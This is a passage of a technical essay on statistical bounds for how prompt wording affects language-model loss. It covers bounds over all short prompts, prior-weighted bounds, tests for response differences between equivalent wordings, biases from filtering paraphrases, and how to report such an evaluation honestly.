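Another kind of guarantee covers all prompts up to a certain length, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a company has a random sample of 10,000 user queries and wants to know how a system prompt of 20 tokens affects the average loss over all its users' queries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ such prompts, or about 10⁹⁴.

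The Bonferroni correction still works with this many candidates, because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With 95% confidence, every prompt's true average loss is at most

√((20 × ln 50,000 + ln(1/0.05)) / (2 × 10,000)) = √(219.4 / 20,000) = 0.105

above the average loss measured on the sample. The margin in the other direction is about the same. For one prompt chosen in advance it would be 0.012, so covering 10⁹⁴ prompts makes the margin less than nine times as wide. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a similar bound for all prompts up to a given length. It also shows that the required number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length.

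The margin of 10.5 points applies even to a system prompt rewritten in response to test results, which was the earlier concern. The final prompt is one of the 10⁹⁴ however much feedback the rewriter gets.

The margin can be smaller for prompts that someone might plausibly write. Before the test, the evaluator gives each prompt p a weight π(p), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows it a failure probability of δ × π(p) instead of an equal share. Then, for all prompts at once,

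true loss ≤ measured loss + √((ln(1/π(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This is a simple case of a PAC-Bayes bound, which can also cover prompts chosen at random. The weights are called a prior, but they don't have to match how often anyone uses a prompt. If the evaluator fixes them before seeing the data, a poor choice makes the bounds looser but not wrong.

A language model is a convenient source of weights because it gives natural text a much higher probability than random tokens. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with short descriptions. With hand-written descriptions for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, CLIP's test error was 25.6%. Equal weights gave an upper bound of 44.8%, and weights from LLaMA-7B gave 31.9%. The bounds assume that CLIP had not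 seen the same images in training. Akinwande and colleagues say this is hard to verify because the training data are not public. The same doubt applies to most language models and benchmarks.

Bounds are much weaker with little data. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. Their best bound, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?" tested on 160 examples, limited the error rate to 46.8% with 90% confidence. The error rate on separate test data was 11.2%.

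The formula printed in their paper gives 61% for this prompt, not the reported 46.8%, which leaves out a factor of two. Solving the underlying inequality exactly gives 37%, so the missing factor does not make 46.8% too low. But the search also tested the more accurate prompts on more examples, which a formula for a fixed sample size does not account for. An evaluator with another 160 examples could avoid these problems by testing only the chosen prompt on them. With 18 errors, the Clopper–Pearson limit would be about 15%.

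The bound cannot identify the worst prompt, because it only limits how far a prompt's measured loss can be from its true loss, and a prompt that nobody has run has no measured loss. Running all 10⁹⁴ prompts is impossible. Akinwande and colleagues used a greedy search, which picks the token that gives the best result at each position in turn. For 20 tokens, this tests about a million prompts, and the same method could pick the token that gives the worst result instead. If that search found a prompt with a measured loss of 0.60, the true loss would almost certainly be at least 0.49. If it found nothing above 0.20, an untested prompt could still have a loss of 1, and neither more queries nor a random sample of prompts would rule that out.

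### Who decides that two wordings mean the same

Someone has to judge which wordings are equivalent in any set of prompts built this way. In its opening example, CluCERT replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline's response to delays, and treats a change in the model's answer as a mistake. But a reader could reasonably find "polite" less complimentary, so a different answer might be right.

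Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, make this judgement an explicit part of a statistical test. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time for "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time for "R.A. Fisher". One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole difference. With enough replies, an ordinary test will always detect such a gap, even though no user would care about it.

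Their test instead checks whether the model answers a new query differently from every harmless rewording of the original. The user first lists the wordings that count as equivalent. The evaluator draws some of them, gives each to the model many times, and records how often it answers yes. The test reports a difference only if the new query's rate differs from all of these rates by more than a set threshold.

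For Fisher, the list combined different titles and spellings of the name with "was a" or "worked as a", and "statistician" or "biostatistician". With this list, the test rarely flagged "R.A. Fisher" but detected the change when "eugenicist" replaced "statistician". It also detected "geneticist" if the number of replies was large enough. With a budget of 5 million replies, one run used 26 wordings and a threshold of 8.5 percentage points. Collecting the replies for the experiments took about 100 hours on one processor and cost about $200.

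The researchers chose to accept "biostatistician" and reject "geneticist", and the data could not have settled that choice. If they had added "geneticist" to the list, the test would have treated that change as harmless. A longer list makes this test less likely to report a problem, but in a search for the worst wording it can only make the model look worse.

The test's error rate is also approximate. It holds for large samples and assumes that the rates for equivalent wordings are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. Acharyya and colleagues point out that the rates they measured were not spread evenly.

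### Removing bad paraphrases

Most evaluators use a judge model or human reviewers to filter paraphrases by meaning. This is legitimate if the filter does not depend on the scores. The wordings that pass are then independent draws from a narrower universe, made up of whatever the paraphraser writes and the filter accepts.

A similarity filter can still remove the wordings on which a model does worst. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) examined the replies of Llama-2-13b-chat to the eleven wordings of each request in RobustAlpacaEval. The worst wording tended to be relatively far from the original in a numerical representation of meaning, and larger distances went with larger drops in quality. If an evaluator discards every paraphrase below a similarity threshold, the resulting bound may be correct but exclude many of the bad wordings. Some of the distant paraphrases may have changed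 the request, however, and similarity scores alone cannot distinguish those from faithful paraphrases that the model handles badly.

Discarding paraphrases after seeing their scores invalidates the bound. Suppose that slightly more than 5% of paraphrases fail, and that all of them keep the original meaning. An evaluator draws 59, reads only the ones that failed, mistakes half of these for bad paraphrases and replaces them with new draws. About 22% of the time, no failures will remain and the evaluator will wrongly certify that at most 5% of paraphrases fail, although the stated chance of this error is 5%.

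Even a reviewer who makes no mistakes can bias the result by checking only the failures. Faulty paraphrases that scored well then stay in the sample and make failures look rarer than they are among faithful paraphrases. Reviewers may be strongly tempted to do this because worst-case scores are very sensitive to low-quality paraphrases. The reviewer should judge every paraphrase with the scores hidden. If someone notices a faulty paraphrase after the scores are revealed, it is safe to keep it and count it as a failure.

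### Two reports of the same test

An evaluator who has tested 299 paraphrases could report the result like this:

> We tested the 3 November 2026 version of the model on paraphrases of the request "How do I cancel my order?" GPT-OSS 20B wrote each paraphrase in a separate call at temperature 1, using the attached instructions. Before the test, a judge model compared each paraphrase with the request and rejected 21 of 320. The tested model replied once to each remaining paraphrase at temperature 0. We fixed the sample size at n = 299 in advance, and the highest loss was 0.30. With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), at most 1% (ε = 0.01) of the paraphrases that this generator produces and this filter accepts have a loss above 0.30.

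A reader can repeat this test, apply it to the next version of the model and compare the two results. If we also assume that customers are at most 20 times as likely to send any given wording as this pipeline is to generate it, then at most 20% of customers who ask this question will get a reply with a loss above 0.30. The report does not justify any conclusion about other requests, or about people who look for a wording that fails.

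The evaluator might instead write:

> We tested 299 paraphrases. With 95% confidence, the model's worst-case loss under rewording is 0.30.

The 95% has no basis here, because no number of random paraphrases can put an upper limit on the worst case. A reader can conclude only that at least one paraphrase had a loss of 0.30, so the worst case is at least that bad.
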